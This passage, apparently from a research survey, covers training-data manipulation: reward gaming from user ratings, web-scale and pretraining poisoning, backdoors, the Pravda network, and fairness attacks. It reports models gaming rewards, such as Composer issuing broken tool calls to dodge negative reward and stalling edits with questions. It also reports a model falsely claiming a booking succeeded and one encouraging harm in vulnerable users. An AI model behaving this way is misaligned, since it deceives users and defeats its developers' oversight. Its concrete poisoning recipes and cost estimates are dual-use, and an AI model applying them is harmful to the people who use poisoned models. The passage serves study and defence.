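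Data from other companies suggest the same weakness. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, in conversations with the potential to disempower users, for example by weakening their control over their own decisions. Users rated these conversations favourably, at least in the short term. The ratings covered whole conversations, and the researchers could not know how the same users would have rated a better reply. But if users had noticed and disliked Claude's behaviour, they should have given lower ratings.

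*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) explains why a team at Meta decided against training its social chatbots directly on predicted thumbs-up reactions. Users often ignored a useful clarifying question and rewarded the final answer, so the prediction model scored long answers higher than questions. Many users gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when the chatbot was thanking them or saying good night, so the model learned to give flattery higher scores. Approval rates also differed between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation, so the model could score a reply by its subject instead of its quality. The team still used the predictions in a smaller role, to help rank candidate replies for use as training examples.

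### When training exploits the measure

The end-of-conversation bias also shows how a model can game its reward. In the experiment by Han and colleagues, users often attached hearts to a friendly goodbye. A model trained heavily on the hearts repeated closing lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!" whether or not the conversation was over. The users were sincerely reacting to a conversation that had gone well, but training reproduced the goodbye because it was easier to copy. The version with the highest weight on hearts received 28% more of them in a live test, while its scores for helpfulness and safety fell.

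Cursor has reported two such problems in Composer. The model calls tools to read files and run commands, and Cursor originally discarded any training example with an invalid call. Jackson and colleagues found that Composer had begun to issue invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because discarded examples never received a negative reward.

Suppose success earns 1 and failure earns −1. If the chance of success is p, the expected reward for an attempt is

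p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

which is negative whenever p is below 50%. A broken call earns 0, so on difficult tasks it beats an honest attempt. Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as negative examples. In the toy version, a broken call then earns −1 and is never better than trying.

The other problem was that Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Part of its reward depended on the code it changed, and it received no penalty for code it did not write. Some questions are useful, but the reward never made it better to stop asking and start editing, and the rate of edits fell sharply. Cursor's engineers noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward. Meta had the opposite problem, because the thumbs-up predictions gave clarifying questions too little credit.

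Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes this kind of gaming harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, whereas real users trying to finish a job will complain, so each exploit in effect becomes a bug report. This argument is convincing when users can see the fault, as when a programmer asks for an edit and receives another question instead. But GPT-4o's users were less likely to object to a reply that agreed with them.

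Users also can't give a model bad ratings for a fault that the product hides from them. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained an eight-billion-parameter model on feedback from simulated users. In one setting, the users asked the model to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that they couldn't see. The users tended to give bad ratings when the model admitted the error, and over several rounds of training it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea.

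The reward model can also be a weak point. Nie and colleagues trained theirs mainly on annotators' choices between replies, including replies to real users' messages. In the twelfth version of their chatbot, the reward model trained on user conversations scored the new version above the old one 70.7% of the time, well above the usual 50% to 65%. A second reward model, trained on internal conversations, did so only 43.7% of the time. The chatbot had become better at scoring well on one reward model, but in live tests the depth of users' engagement fell by 2.9%. The team now treats a large gap between the two reward models, or an unusually high score from either, as a warning.

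A model can learn to exploit only a few users, which makes the exploitation harder to notice. Williams and colleagues simulated users who discussed problems such as drug use with a chatbot acting as a therapist. Most users rewarded good advice. A minority, whose background information suggested they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, rewarded encouragement of the harmful behaviour. Even when this minority was only 2% of users, the model learned to encourage their harmful behaviour while treating everyone else appropriately. The trained models often scored no worse than the originals on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

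Attempts to prevent this had mixed results. Adding safety examples to the training data did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but improved the model's scores on safety tests, which could make developers overconfident. Having another language model remove problematic conversations from the data worked better in some settings, but in others it led to subtler manipulation.

All of these users were simulated, and the clues to their vulnerability were probably clearer than in most real conversations. But the simulation is also informative about deliberate attacks, because the 2% were in effect scripted accounts that consistently rewarded bad behaviour, and the training algorithm could not distinguish them from sincere users. A manipulator could in principle use such accounts, all posing as the same kind of person, to train a model to mistreat real people who fit that description.

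## Planting material in public web data

Web text reaches a model less directly than ratings, which the product itself collects. Someone publishes a page, a crawler (a program that downloads pages automatically) copies it, filters keep or discard it, and developers train a model on what is left. When boyd warned that manipulators were eyeing the Reddit and Twitter posts that engineers use for training, she did not estimate how much planted text would reach the training data or how much would be needed to affect a model. Researchers have since estimated both, mostly by studying image collections, Wikipedia and website comments.

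### Datasets that change after someone has checked them

LAION-400M, a dataset for training image models, lists the web addresses of about 400 million images, with a caption for each. The creators of such datasets often don't distribute the images because of storage costs, privacy and copyright, so developers have to download them from the listed addresses. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) pointed out that an image can change between the day the creators collect it and the day a developer downloads it. Domain names lapse when their owners stop paying for them, and anyone who buys a lapsed name can choose what developers download from its old addresses.

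At 2023 prices, $60 a year would have bought enough lapsed domains to control at least 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images. The same sum would have bought control of the same share of COYO-700M, a similar dataset. Older datasets are easier to poison because more of their domains have lapsed, but COYO-700M was vulnerable on the day of its release because some domains had lapsed during the nearly one year its creators spent collecting it.

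An attack can succeed by replacing a tiny fraction of a dataset's images. Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M, 0.00025% of the total, and trained a model on the result. Their attempts to make the model misclassify a chosen image succeeded 60% of the time, and their attempts to get a chosen image flagged as unsafe succeeded more than 90% of the time.

Sites that anyone can edit have a different weakness. Wikipedia forbids crawlers from copying its live pages and instead publishes snapshots, twice a month for the English edition. Volunteers revert most vandalism quickly, but a malicious edit that is still live when the snapshot process copies the article stays in that snapshot permanently. The process copied articles in a predictable order, so a manipulator could estimate when it would reach a particular article.

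Carlini and colleagues used records of past edits, without making any edits themselves, to estimate that a manipulator could get malicious changes to 6.5% of English Wikipedia articles into a snapshot. Their estimates for other languages ranged from about 1% to 25%. They did not expect anyone to reach such rates in practice, because Wikipedia limits how fast people can edit and bans vandals. When a model is continuously retrained, how long the malicious changes stay in its training data depends on whether the developer keeps old snapshots or replaces them.

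The maintainers of six of the ten datasets in the study now publish a cryptographic hash for each image, a short code computed from the file that no longer matches if the file changes. Carlini and colleagues also added a hash check to the most popular download tool. Of 3.3 million images in a collection from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. The check would therefore discard 1.8 million images, although the websites had probably just resized or compressed many of them. It also cannot detect an image that was already malicious when the dataset's creators first collected it.

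For Wikipedia, the researchers proposed copying articles in random order, or delaying each snapshot so that it could include trusted editors' corrections. Researchers at Wikimedia, the organisation behind Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness, but the paper does not report that Wikimedia adopted either proposal.

Carlini and colleagues also looked for signs that anyone had already bought domains to poison a dataset. They searched two collections for domains that had new owners and now returned different images. They found one, and its new owner was using it to show advertisements.

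### Getting past the filters

A model may never learn from text put on a web page, because developers discard most of what crawlers collect. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* how often a comment on a public website would reach a training set. As with the Reddit posts in boyd's warning, strangers write these comments on somebody else's site.

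The researchers examined 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use. They found comment sections on 3.4% of the pages. In simulations, 71.9% of planted comments survived the conversion of the page to plain text, and 5.5% of those survived the filters used to build an open dataset called Dolma 3. The chance that a comment aimed at a random page ends up in the training data is therefore

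0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

A manipulator would have to try roughly 190,000 pages, about 6,000 of which would have comment sections, to get 250 comments into the final dataset. That is a lot of work for one person but not for a program that posts automatically. Advertisements did not work because their content does not appear in the plain text of the page.

These figures could be too high. Graf and colleagues posted comments only on test sites they had built themselves, so they did not measure how many real sites would block an automated campaign. They also studied one set of filters, and commercial developers may use stricter ones.

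### The 250-document experiment

The target of 250 comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). The researchers studied pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict the next token in a large body of text. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter, so larger models received more text. For the two smallest sizes, they also tried half and double that amount.

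The researchers planted a simple backdoor meant to make the model write gibberish whenever its input contained a certain trigger phrase. Each poisoned document consisted of ordinary text, then the trigger, then several hundred random tokens. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 of these documents into the training data and trained three models for each configuration, 72 in total.

The researchers measured success by comparing the perplexity of the models' output with and without the trigger. Perplexity is e raised to the average loss per token, so text in which every token had a probability of 1 in 50 has a perplexity of 50. An increase of more than 50 meant the text had noticeably broken down. With 250 documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, but 100 documents were not enough for a successful attack.

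The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens. That was 0.0035% of the standard training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The largest model trained on 260 billion tokens, with more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this made no clear difference to the result.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in two other settings. They trained a model with 6.9 billion parameters to switch from English to German after a trigger, and fine-tuned a chat model to obey harmful requests followed by a trigger. For the chat model, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on how many poisoned examples the attack needed.

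### Why the number can matter more than the share

As in the ratings experiment by Hillel and colleagues, clean data on other subjects do little to counteract the poison. If a meaningless trigger appears only in the planted documents, gibberish follows every occurrence of it in the training data, whether the dataset contains a million other documents or a billion. An ideal learner, as in the formula by Hardt and colleagues, would need only one such document, but in these experiments the threshold was between 100 and 250.

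Training on clean data can still make a model forget a backdoor. In the language-switching experiment, the backdoor slowly weakened when Souly and colleagues continued training on only clean text for at least 1,700 steps. The rate depended on how they had mixed the poison into the earlier data. Larger models may offset this effect because they learn more from each example, which could explain why the threshold hardly changed with model size.

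The argument does not apply to an attempt to make a model worse at everything. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained models on data with different shares ε of corrupted text. They measured Δ, the relative increase in perplexity on clean text, and found roughly

Δ ≈ C · εᵃ

where C and a depend on the model's size and how long it has trained. Here the share does matter. If a were 1, for example, doubling the clean data would roughly halve the damage. A manipulator with a fixed number of documents would therefore do less and less general damage as datasets grew, even if the same number could still plant a backdoor.

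Producing gibberish is about the easiest behaviour to plant, because any random output will do. Souly and colleagues left open whether more complex behaviour needs more poisoned documents. Their largest model is small by commercial standards, so the number needed could rise or fall in larger models. They also did not test whether backdoors planted during pretraining would survive the later training that turns a base model into a chatbot.

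### What survives later training

A year earlier, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) had examined that last question with larger doses in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*. They pretrained models of up to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned. They then trained the models on examples of good replies and, after that, used DPO for preference tuning. The poisoned text was meant to make the models write gibberish, repeat private instructions, obey harmful requests, or favour one product or false fact over its alternative. The first three depended on a trigger, while the last would affect every user who asked about the subject.

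Every behaviour except obedience to harmful requests persisted measurably. The gibberish attack also persisted when only 0.001% of the tokens were poisoned. That is a million tokens, a little more than twice the amount in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents, so for this one behaviour, the effect of a small amount of poisoned text can survive at least some kinds of later training.

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a more dangerous behaviour, in which an agent runs a harmful command when its input contains a trigger. They poisoned the pretraining data of agents that carry out tasks by typing commands on a computer. They then used only clean data for the later training, which consisted of training on examples, preference tuning, and reinforcement learning on real command-line tasks. One trigger was a rare string that an attacker would have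 to insert into the agent's input, and the other was ordinary text that could appear in a user's own request.

Graf and colleagues trained models too. They planted comments favouring one company over a rival, such as Citroën over Renault, and measured how often a model found the favourable statement more likely than the same statement with the names swapped. The table shows the largest model in the two experiments from 2026:

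| Study | Planted behaviour | Poison in pretraining | Result after later training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues, 4 billion parameters | Harmful command, ordinary trigger | 0.1% of tokens | 92.7% of prompts |
| Same | Harmful command, rare trigger | 0.1% of tokens | 10.5% of prompts |
| Same, one training run | Harmful command, rare trigger | 2,500 documents | 1.4% of prompts |
| Graf and colleagues, 1.3 billion parameters | Preference for one company | 0.1% of tokens | 54.0%, against 51.3% for a clean model |

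Hu and colleagues gave the agent 32 attempts at each prompt and counted a success if it ran the command at least once, so the rate for a single attempt is lower. Even on this generous measure, 2,500 documents had only a slight effect, although that is ten times the number that was enough to make Souly and colleagues' models produce gibberish. Running a command is harder to plant, but later training may account for some of the difference, because these agents had gone through it, unlike Souly and colleagues' models.

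The two studies found opposite effects of model size. Hu and colleagues' success rate with the ordinary trigger rose from 13.1% at 0.6 billion parameters to 51.9% at 1.7 billion and 92.7% at 4 billion. In Graf and colleagues' study, the planted preference after later training was 7.4 percentage points above the clean model's in the smallest model, which had 65 million parameters, but only 2.7 points above it in the largest. The gap in the largest model had been 19 points before the later training.

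One possible reason is that ordinary training examples rarely contradict a link between a trigger and a command, while a preference between two companies conflicts with what the model otherwise learns about giving balanced answers. But the experiments also differ in their data, later training and measures of success, and neither tested a model of commercial size. A company should not assume that a larger model will be safer or that final training will remove what the model learned from manipulated pretraining data.

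### False medical claims

In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang, Alyakin and colleagues (2025) put false medical information into The Pile, a widely used collection of training text, and trained models on it. Replacing 0.001% of the training data made the models significantly more likely to produce harmful medical content, according to a summary by NYU Langone, the New York hospital system where some of the researchers work.

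Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* reports that the corrupted models still performed as well as clean ones on the usual tests. As in the experiments on false ratings, testing did not reveal the corruption. Alber and colleagues therefore proposed checking a model's answers against a knowledge graph, a database of established relationships such as which drug treats which disease.

In this experiment, the researchers altered the dataset directly, so they did not have to get their articles past a crawler and a filter. The paper's supplementary information indicates that most mentions of medical concepts in The Pile come from PubMed, a set of biomedical research databases where an outsider can't just post an article. But names of specific medicines were among the rarest terms, so a small number of false pages could make up much of the training data about one of them.

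### Data voids

In 2019 danah boyd and Michael Golebiewski used the term "data void" for a topic or search term on which so little material exists that a few new pages can dominate it. They were writing about search engines, but the idea also helps explain the results on training data. If 10 pages discuss a subject and someone publishes 250 more, the new pages make up 96% of the total, compared with 0.25% if 100,000 pages already discuss it.

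A trigger that nobody else uses is an extreme case of a data void. The 250 documents in Souly and colleagues' experiment were a tiny part of the dataset but all of its material on the trigger. Manipulators can create a void by inventing a name or phrase, or wait for one to appear, for example when a little-known person is suddenly in the news.

The 250-document experiment taught a model to react to a string. It doesn't show that 250 web pages can make a model state a claim about a little-known laboratory as fact, which the model would have to do however users worded their questions. Even if little else has been written about the laboratory, the model may have learned enough about laboratories in general to treat the claim as implausible.

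### The Pravda network

The Pravda network is the best-known suspected attempt to fill such gaps for chatbots. It consists of about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). In February 2025 the American Sunlight Project, a group that studies disinformation, warned that the network seemed aimed at chatbots more than at human readers. Targeting chatbots in this way is now called "LLM grooming".

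The next month NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, published an audit with an alarming result. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) followed in April with a smaller study, which they reported in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review*.

| | NewsGuard, March 2025 | Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 (ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok-2) |
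| Material tested | 15 false narratives | 13 prompts, 416 answers |
| Answers that repeated a false claim | 33% | 5% (21 answers) |
| Answers that cited a Pravda site | Not comparable | 8% (34 answers) |

Techdirt's *Automated ‘Pravda’ Propaganda Network Retooled To Embed Pro-Russian Narratives* gives the size of NewsGuard's sample. Alyukov and colleagues quote NewsGuard's 33% figure but criticise NewsGuard for not publishing all the audit's prompts or its rules for classifying answers. They also say the audit used obscure prompts designed to get around chatbots' safeguards and counted some answers in which the chatbot had identified the claim as disinformation.

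The study put each of its 13 prompts to four chatbots from two cities, Manchester and Bern, with four sessions per chatbot in each city, which produced 32 answers per prompt and 416 in total. Most chatbots gave nearly the same verdict each time they received a given prompt, so the 416 answers provide much less information than answers to 416 different questions would. The results also varied by chatbot. Gemini supported false claims in 13.5% of its answers, while nearly all the links to Pravda sites came from Copilot.

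The choice of prompts strongly affects the results of both audits. Alyukov and colleagues took five prompts from NewsGuard, wrote five about very specific claims in Pravda stories, and wrote three about false claims that the mainstream press had widely debunked. NewsGuard's prompts produced 14 citations of Pravda sites in 160 answers, the specific prompts produced 20 in 160, and the prompts about widely debunked claims produced none in 96. With more prompts of the last kind, the overall rate would have been lower. Neither 33% nor 5% is therefore an estimate of how often ordinary users receive Russian disinformation.

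Of the 34 answers that cited a Pravda site, only four used the link to support a false claim. Of the other 30, about two-thirds warned that the claim was unverified or connected it to disinformation, while a third presented the Pravda site as one side of "conflicting reports". Only one explicitly identified the site as a source of disinformation.

Alyukov and colleagues conclude that data voids explain these citations better than grooming does. They argue that successful grooming would have made Pravda sites appear in answers to all kinds of prompts. That is good evidence against the idea that the network has changed chatbots' views of the war in general. It is weaker evidence against deliberate manipulation, because a competent manipulator would choose subjects on which nobody else has published. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), an investigation for the Institute for Strategic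 Dialogue, describes earlier research suggesting that the two explanations are compatible, since hostile states may be trying to influence chatbots by targeting data voids. Alyukov and colleagues also acknowledge that someone can create a void artificially.

Later evidence about the network's effect, as distinct from its intentions, is mildly reassuring. In November 2025 the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) published an informal test that produced no Pravda links. ChatGPT and Copilot rejected two of NewsGuard's false claims and linked to fact-checkers. The test was anecdotal, and chatbots change too often for it to show how any of them would respond now.

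### Learned in training or found by search

Neither audit shows that the Pravda network has poisoned a model's training data. Chatbots with web access can find and summarise a page within seconds, without a change to their parameters. When Copilot links to a Pravda article, it has most likely just retrieved that article. When a chatbot repeats a false claim without a link, it may have learned the claim in training, found it in a search result it didn't cite, or taken it from a leading question.

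Investigators can separate these explanations with controlled tests. If the chatbot repeats details of a claim that first appeared after the model's training data ended, it probably found them by search. For older claims, investigators need to turn off web access and compare how often the model accepts the network's claims with how often it accepts similar invented claims that nobody has published. If the rates are about the same, the model is probably just too agreeable. If it accepts 30% of the network's claims but only 10% of the invented ones, it has probably learned something from the network or from people who repeated its stories.

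What a company can do depends on whether its chatbot retrieved a claim from the Pravda network or learned it in training. The company can block retrieval from known Pravda domains almost immediately, but that won't remove a claim the model has already learned. Excluding the domains from the next training set only partly helps, because other sites repeat their claims. EUvsDisinfo, a European Union project that tracks Russian disinformation, notes that Wikipedia has quoted sources in the network. Developers who exclude Pravda sites will usually still train on Wikipedia.

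## How manipulated data and the defences against it affect fairness

A few false records can dominate what a model learns about a small group of people, because the model has little other data about them. A filter meant to catch those records may also delete much of the group's real data.

### Two measures of fairness

A model that approves or refuses loans can treat a group unfairly in at least two ways. It may approve the group's members less often than other people, or it may make more mistakes about them. For two groups, A and B, the first difference is

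parity gap = |P(approved | A) − P(approved | B)|

Researchers call a gap of zero demographic parity.

The second measure, the error gap, compares the groups on false refusals, as a share of the applicants who would have repaid, and on false approvals, as a share of those who would not have. The gap is the larger of the two differences. Some researchers compare only false refusals and call equality on that measure equal opportunity.

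The two measures can conflict. Suppose 60 of 100 applicants in group A would repay a loan, but only 40 of 100 in group B. A lender who predicts perfectly approves those people, so the error gap is zero and the parity gap is 20 percentage points. A lender who approves 50 people from each group has no parity gap, but must refuse at least 10 people in A who would have repaid and approve at least 10 in B who would not. Even with no other mistakes, A's false refusal rate is 17% (10 of 60), while B's is zero. A company that monitors only one gap could therefore miss an attack that widens the other.

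### Unfairness as the attacker's aim

In 2020 researchers began to design poisoning attacks whose purpose was to make a model unfair. Solans, Biggio and Castillo (2020), in *Poisoning Attacks on Algorithmic Fairness*, started from the two-level problem that any poisoner faces and gave the attacker this goal to maximise:

V = Σ ℓ(favourable) over the disadvantaged + λ · Σ ℓ(unfavourable) over the advantaged

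Here ℓ is the model's loss if the answer in brackets were the right one for that person, and λ makes the two groups count equally. V is large when the model confidently refuses disadvantaged people and confidently approves advantaged ones, whether or not those decisions are correct.

They tested the attack on 2,000 invented people and on COMPAS, a set of records about 6,167 offenders in Broward County, Florida. The COMPAS models predicted who would be arrested again within two years. The poisoned models wrongly gave the unfavourable prediction to more people in the disadvantaged group and the favourable one to more people in the advantaged group, while overall accuracy fell by less. An ordinary attack on accuracy affected fairness much less, so the unfairness was not just a side effect of making the model less accurate.

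Solans and colleagues also designed poison without access to the developer's model, using a stand-in trained on similar data, and it still worked. But when this poison made up more than about 20% of the data, its effects became erratic, and accuracy sometimes fell so far that a developer would easily have noticed. Poison designed for logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, had weaker effects on models built from decision trees.

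Mehrabi, Naveed and colleagues (2020), in *Exacerbating Algorithmic Bias through Fairness Attacks*, suggested why someone might attack a model's fairness. An attacker could discredit a government agency by making its model look unfair, or profit from biased credit decisions. They tested two kinds of attack on three datasets: COMPAS, German credit data and a survey of drug use. In each, the groups were defined by gender.

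In an "anchoring" attack, the attacker picks a real person and adds false records of very similar people with the opposite outcome. For example, if a woman with a steady job has good credit, the attacker adds records of similar women with bad credit, and the model starts to reject women like her. A second attack adjusts the false records to strengthen the statistical link between gender and the model's score. This second attack had the largest effect on fairness, while anchoring was faster and usually reduced accuracy less.

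A more recent attack comes from Chan and Tong (2025), in *Adversarial Bias*. It trains a stand-in model and finds people whose predictions don't match their group, such as disadvantaged people with a favourable prediction. It then adds copies of their records with the outcome that does match, and repeats the process. Chan and Tong compared it with random anchoring on the same three datasets. The table gives their results for logistic regression, in percentage points, using the most unfair of 100 candidate sets of anchoring data:

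| Dataset | Attack | Accuracy | Parity gap | Error gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | Anchoring | −6.5 | +37.2 | +37.0 |
| German credit | Chan and Tong's | −23.5 | +78.2 | +82.8 |
| Drug use | Anchoring | −14.5 | +38.5 | +43.9 |
| Drug use | Chan and Tong's | −24.4 | +78.7 | +83.4 |
| COMPAS | Anchoring | −13.4 | +60.8 | +66.5 |
| COMPAS | Chan and Tong's | −28.1 | +76.8 | +77.0 |

These effects are very large, but the attacker added as many false records as there were real ones. Results also depended on the model. Against a decision tree trained on COMPAS, anchoring reduced the parity gap by about 6 points, while the new attack increased it by 78.

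Chan and Tong say their attack can go unnoticed if nobody monitors fairness. That seems unlikely when accuracy falls by 23 to 28 points, unless the test data are poisoned too. On their figures for COMPAS, a model that decided by gender alone would correctly classify about 51% of the real records and all of the false ones. A developer who tested it on a sample of the combined data would measure an accuracy of about 75%.

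All these experiments used public datasets, so they are evidence that such attacks are possible, but not that anyone has carried one out. Few outsiders could supply half of a lender's records, but they would need far fewer records to harm a small group.

### Why small groups are cheaper to harm

Suppose a lender has 10,000 training records, half with favourable outcomes, and 500 of the 10,000 come from group B. A manipulator adds 100 false records of group B members with unfavourable outcomes, about 1% of the data.

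| | Favourable before | Favourable after |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 5,000 of 10,000 (50%) | 5,000 of 10,100 (49.5%) |
| Group A | 4,750 of 9,500 (50%) | 4,750 of 9,500 (50%) |
| Group B | 250 of 500 (50%) | 250 of 600 (41.7%) |

The overall rate hardly moves, while B's falls by more than eight points. Producing the same fall in A would take 1,900 false records, 19 times as many, because A is 19 times as large. If a group has n records and a favourable rate of p, adding k false unfavourable records changes the rate to

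p / (1 + k/n)

so the damage depends on k as a share of the group and not of the whole dataset.

Solans and colleagues adopted US regulators' rule of thumb that a disadvantaged group's favourable rate should be at least four-fifths of the advantaged group's. In this example, 125 false records would bring B's rate down to 40%, exactly four-fifths of A's, and one more would break the rule. A model trained on these data might not reproduce the rates exactly, but training would push it to score B's members lower if its inputs included their group or something that correlates with it, such as their postcode.

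Frequent retraining further reduces the number of false records needed. If the 10,000 records arrive evenly over a year and the lender retrains each month on the latest month alone, B contributes only about 42 records to each round. Eight false records would then have about the same effect on that month's model as 100 had on the model trained on the whole year's data.

In *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*, Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (2020) found that attacks on one part of a population worked on a variety of datasets and models, and that existing defences had clear limits. Unlike a backdoor, a subpopulation attack needs no trigger, because the model makes mistakes about ordinary members of the targeted group. That makes the attack very hard to notice. Even if a model were wrong about every member of a group making up 1% of the population, its overall accuracy could fall by at most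 one percentage point.

These attacks can also target groups that discrimination law doesn't protect. *Fragile Giants* (2024) places the attacks between those that degrade the model generally and those on individual examples, and describes a method that finds subpopulations by grouping examples that the model represents similarly. For a lender, one such group might be people who rent their homes and work at night. The lender may not have identified that group or checked whether the model treats its members fairly.

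### The limits of any training method

Jagielski and colleagues also proved that, under some assumptions, no defence against subpopulation attacks is possible. *Fairness-Aware PAC Learning from Corrupted Data* (Konstantinov and Lampert, 2021) proves a related result, that on some problems no training method can rule out serious unfairness, however much data the developer collects.

Each record is selected at random with probability α, which must be below one half, and the adversary can replace the selected records with anything. The adversary knows the clean data, the true pattern in the population and the training method, while the developer sees only the corrupted data.

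The proof relies on two possible worlds that the adversary makes look the same. For example, loan applicants might include two rare types, night-shift workers and seasonal workers. In the first world, all the night-shift workers belong to group B and repay their loans, and all the seasonal workers belong to group A and default. In the second world, the groups and outcomes are reversed. In either world, the adversary adds records from the other one until both versions of the records are equally common.

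The lender now has the same data in both worlds. If its model must approve one type and refuse the other, either choice will be wrong in one world, where the model will refuse people in B who would have repaid and approve people in A who will default. More data doesn't help, just as it doesn't help a developer tell real drift from an identical manufactured change.

In that construction, the wrong choice also costs the lender some accuracy. Konstantinov and Lampert proved that the adversary can sometimes avoid even this warning sign. For some problems, with a probability of at least one half, the trained model is as accurate as any available model but has an unnecessary parity gap of at least

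min(α/2P, 1)

where P is the smaller group's share of the population. If the adversary controls 1% of the data, the minimum extra gap is:

| Smaller group's share | Extra parity gap |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 point |
| 20% | 2.5 points |
| 5% | 10 points |
| 1% | 50 points |

For equal opportunity, the corresponding formula uses the share of all records that are both favourable and from the smaller group. The lender's data has 250 such records out of 10,000, so the formula gives an extra gap of about 19 points in false refusals.

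The result is for the worst case, so it shows that hard problems exist but not that every lender faces one. A model that approves everybody has no parity gap whatever the adversary does, though it would be of little use. Real manipulators also rarely know the clean data. Konstantinov and Lampert designed training methods that limit the damage to a constant times α/P, but the constant is large. With 1% corruption and a group of 5%, their limit on the extra parity gap is above 100 points, which is larger than any possible gap.

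*On the Vulnerability of Fairness Constrained Learning to Malicious Noise* (Blum, Okoroafor and colleagues, 2023) shows that the result can be partly avoided by letting a model make some decisions at random. Such a model can achieve demographic parity and lose accuracy only in proportion to α, which is the best possible even without a fairness requirement. For other definitions of fairness, the loss could be proportional to α, proportional to √α, or a constant. A loss proportional to √α can be much larger than one proportional to α, because when α is 1%, √α is 10%. Random decisions also mean that two identical applicants can be treated differently, which these measures don't include.

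### Filters that remove the group

A developer who worries about false records may delete the most unusual ones. These are usually the records furthest from the average, which is largely determined by the majority. Suppose the lender, with its original 10,000 records, deletes the 500 most unusual, and half of them belong to group B. Group B loses 250 of its 500 records, or 50%, while group A loses 250 of its 9,500, or 2.6%.

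The filter also makes the next attack easier, because B now has only 250 records and 50 false ones will do the damage that previously took 100. The filter may not undo an earlier attack either. If it deletes false records about B at the same rate as real ones, B's favourable rate stays at 41.7%, and the model has less data about B than before. The filter helps B only if it deletes the false records at a higher rate than the real ones.

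The best-known measurement of this effect comes from a filter that had nothing to do with poisoning. The Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus (C4) is a collection of web text that developers have used to train several language models. Its creators deleted every document that contained any word on a list of "bad" words, which somebody had originally drawn up for a search engine's autocomplete. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, compared versions of the corpus with and without this step, which removed about 30 million of 395 million documents:

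| Most likely variety of English | Documents removed |
|---|---|
| African American | 42% |
| Hispanic-aligned | 32% |
| Other | 7.2% |
| White-aligned | 6.2% |

Much of what the list removed was harmless. When Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 of the deleted documents into 50 clusters by topic, only 31% fell into clusters that were largely sexual. Other clusters contained documents about medicine, science, law and politics. In a small sample of deleted documents that contained the word "gay", 36% were neither offensive nor sexual. People who use the listed words innocently have no reason to avoid them, but manipulators do, so a word list can delete innocent text and miss the manipulator's.

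The percentages depend on a model that guessed each document's variety of English. It was trained on tweets and may make more mistakes on web pages. The corpus's low share of African American English also came mostly from the web itself, earlier filters or the dialect model's errors, rather than from the blocklist. The share was 0.07% after filtering and, working backwards from the 42% removal rate, only about 0.11% before the blocklist.

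Newer research suggests the problem persists. *Data Caricatures* (2025) reports that modern, openly available training corpora often underrepresent and misrepresent African American Language. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and tested the filters they found. The filters reduced harmful content but also made groups vulnerable to discrimination even less visible in the data.

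Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, then audited four filters on sentences from Common Crawl. The differences between filters were as striking as those between groups:

| Sentences that mention | List of sexual words | List of slurs |
|---|---|---|
| Transgender people | 76.8% flagged | 3.5% flagged |
| Cisgender people (those who are not transgender) | 48.5% flagged | 5.7% flagged |

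The list of sexual words also flagged 61.4% of sentences about women, compared with 47.3% of those about men. It flagged 99.3% of sentences about Central Americans, while HateBERT, a model trained on posts from banned Reddit communities, flagged 0.4%. Stranisci and colleagues conclude that all the filters flag marginalised groups too often, but these results are more mixed, and a developer's choice of filter can change which group has its text removed.

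The rates also look higher than they would in an ordinary corpus, because they cover only sentences that at least one of the four filters flagged. Two linguistics students who reviewed 500 sentences would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged. But the researchers deliberately included many sentences in the sample on which the systems disagreed, so that figure probably doesn't apply to everything the filters remove.

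Losing data doesn't automatically make a model unfair. Dodge and colleagues expected models trained on the filtered text to work badly for the people the filter excluded, but they did not train models to test this. The evidence linking data loss to unfairness is stronger for data in tables, such as loan records. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024) cites studies in which common cleaning steps removed records of historically disadvantaged groups and made the resulting models less fair.

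### Do fairness corrections help the attacker?

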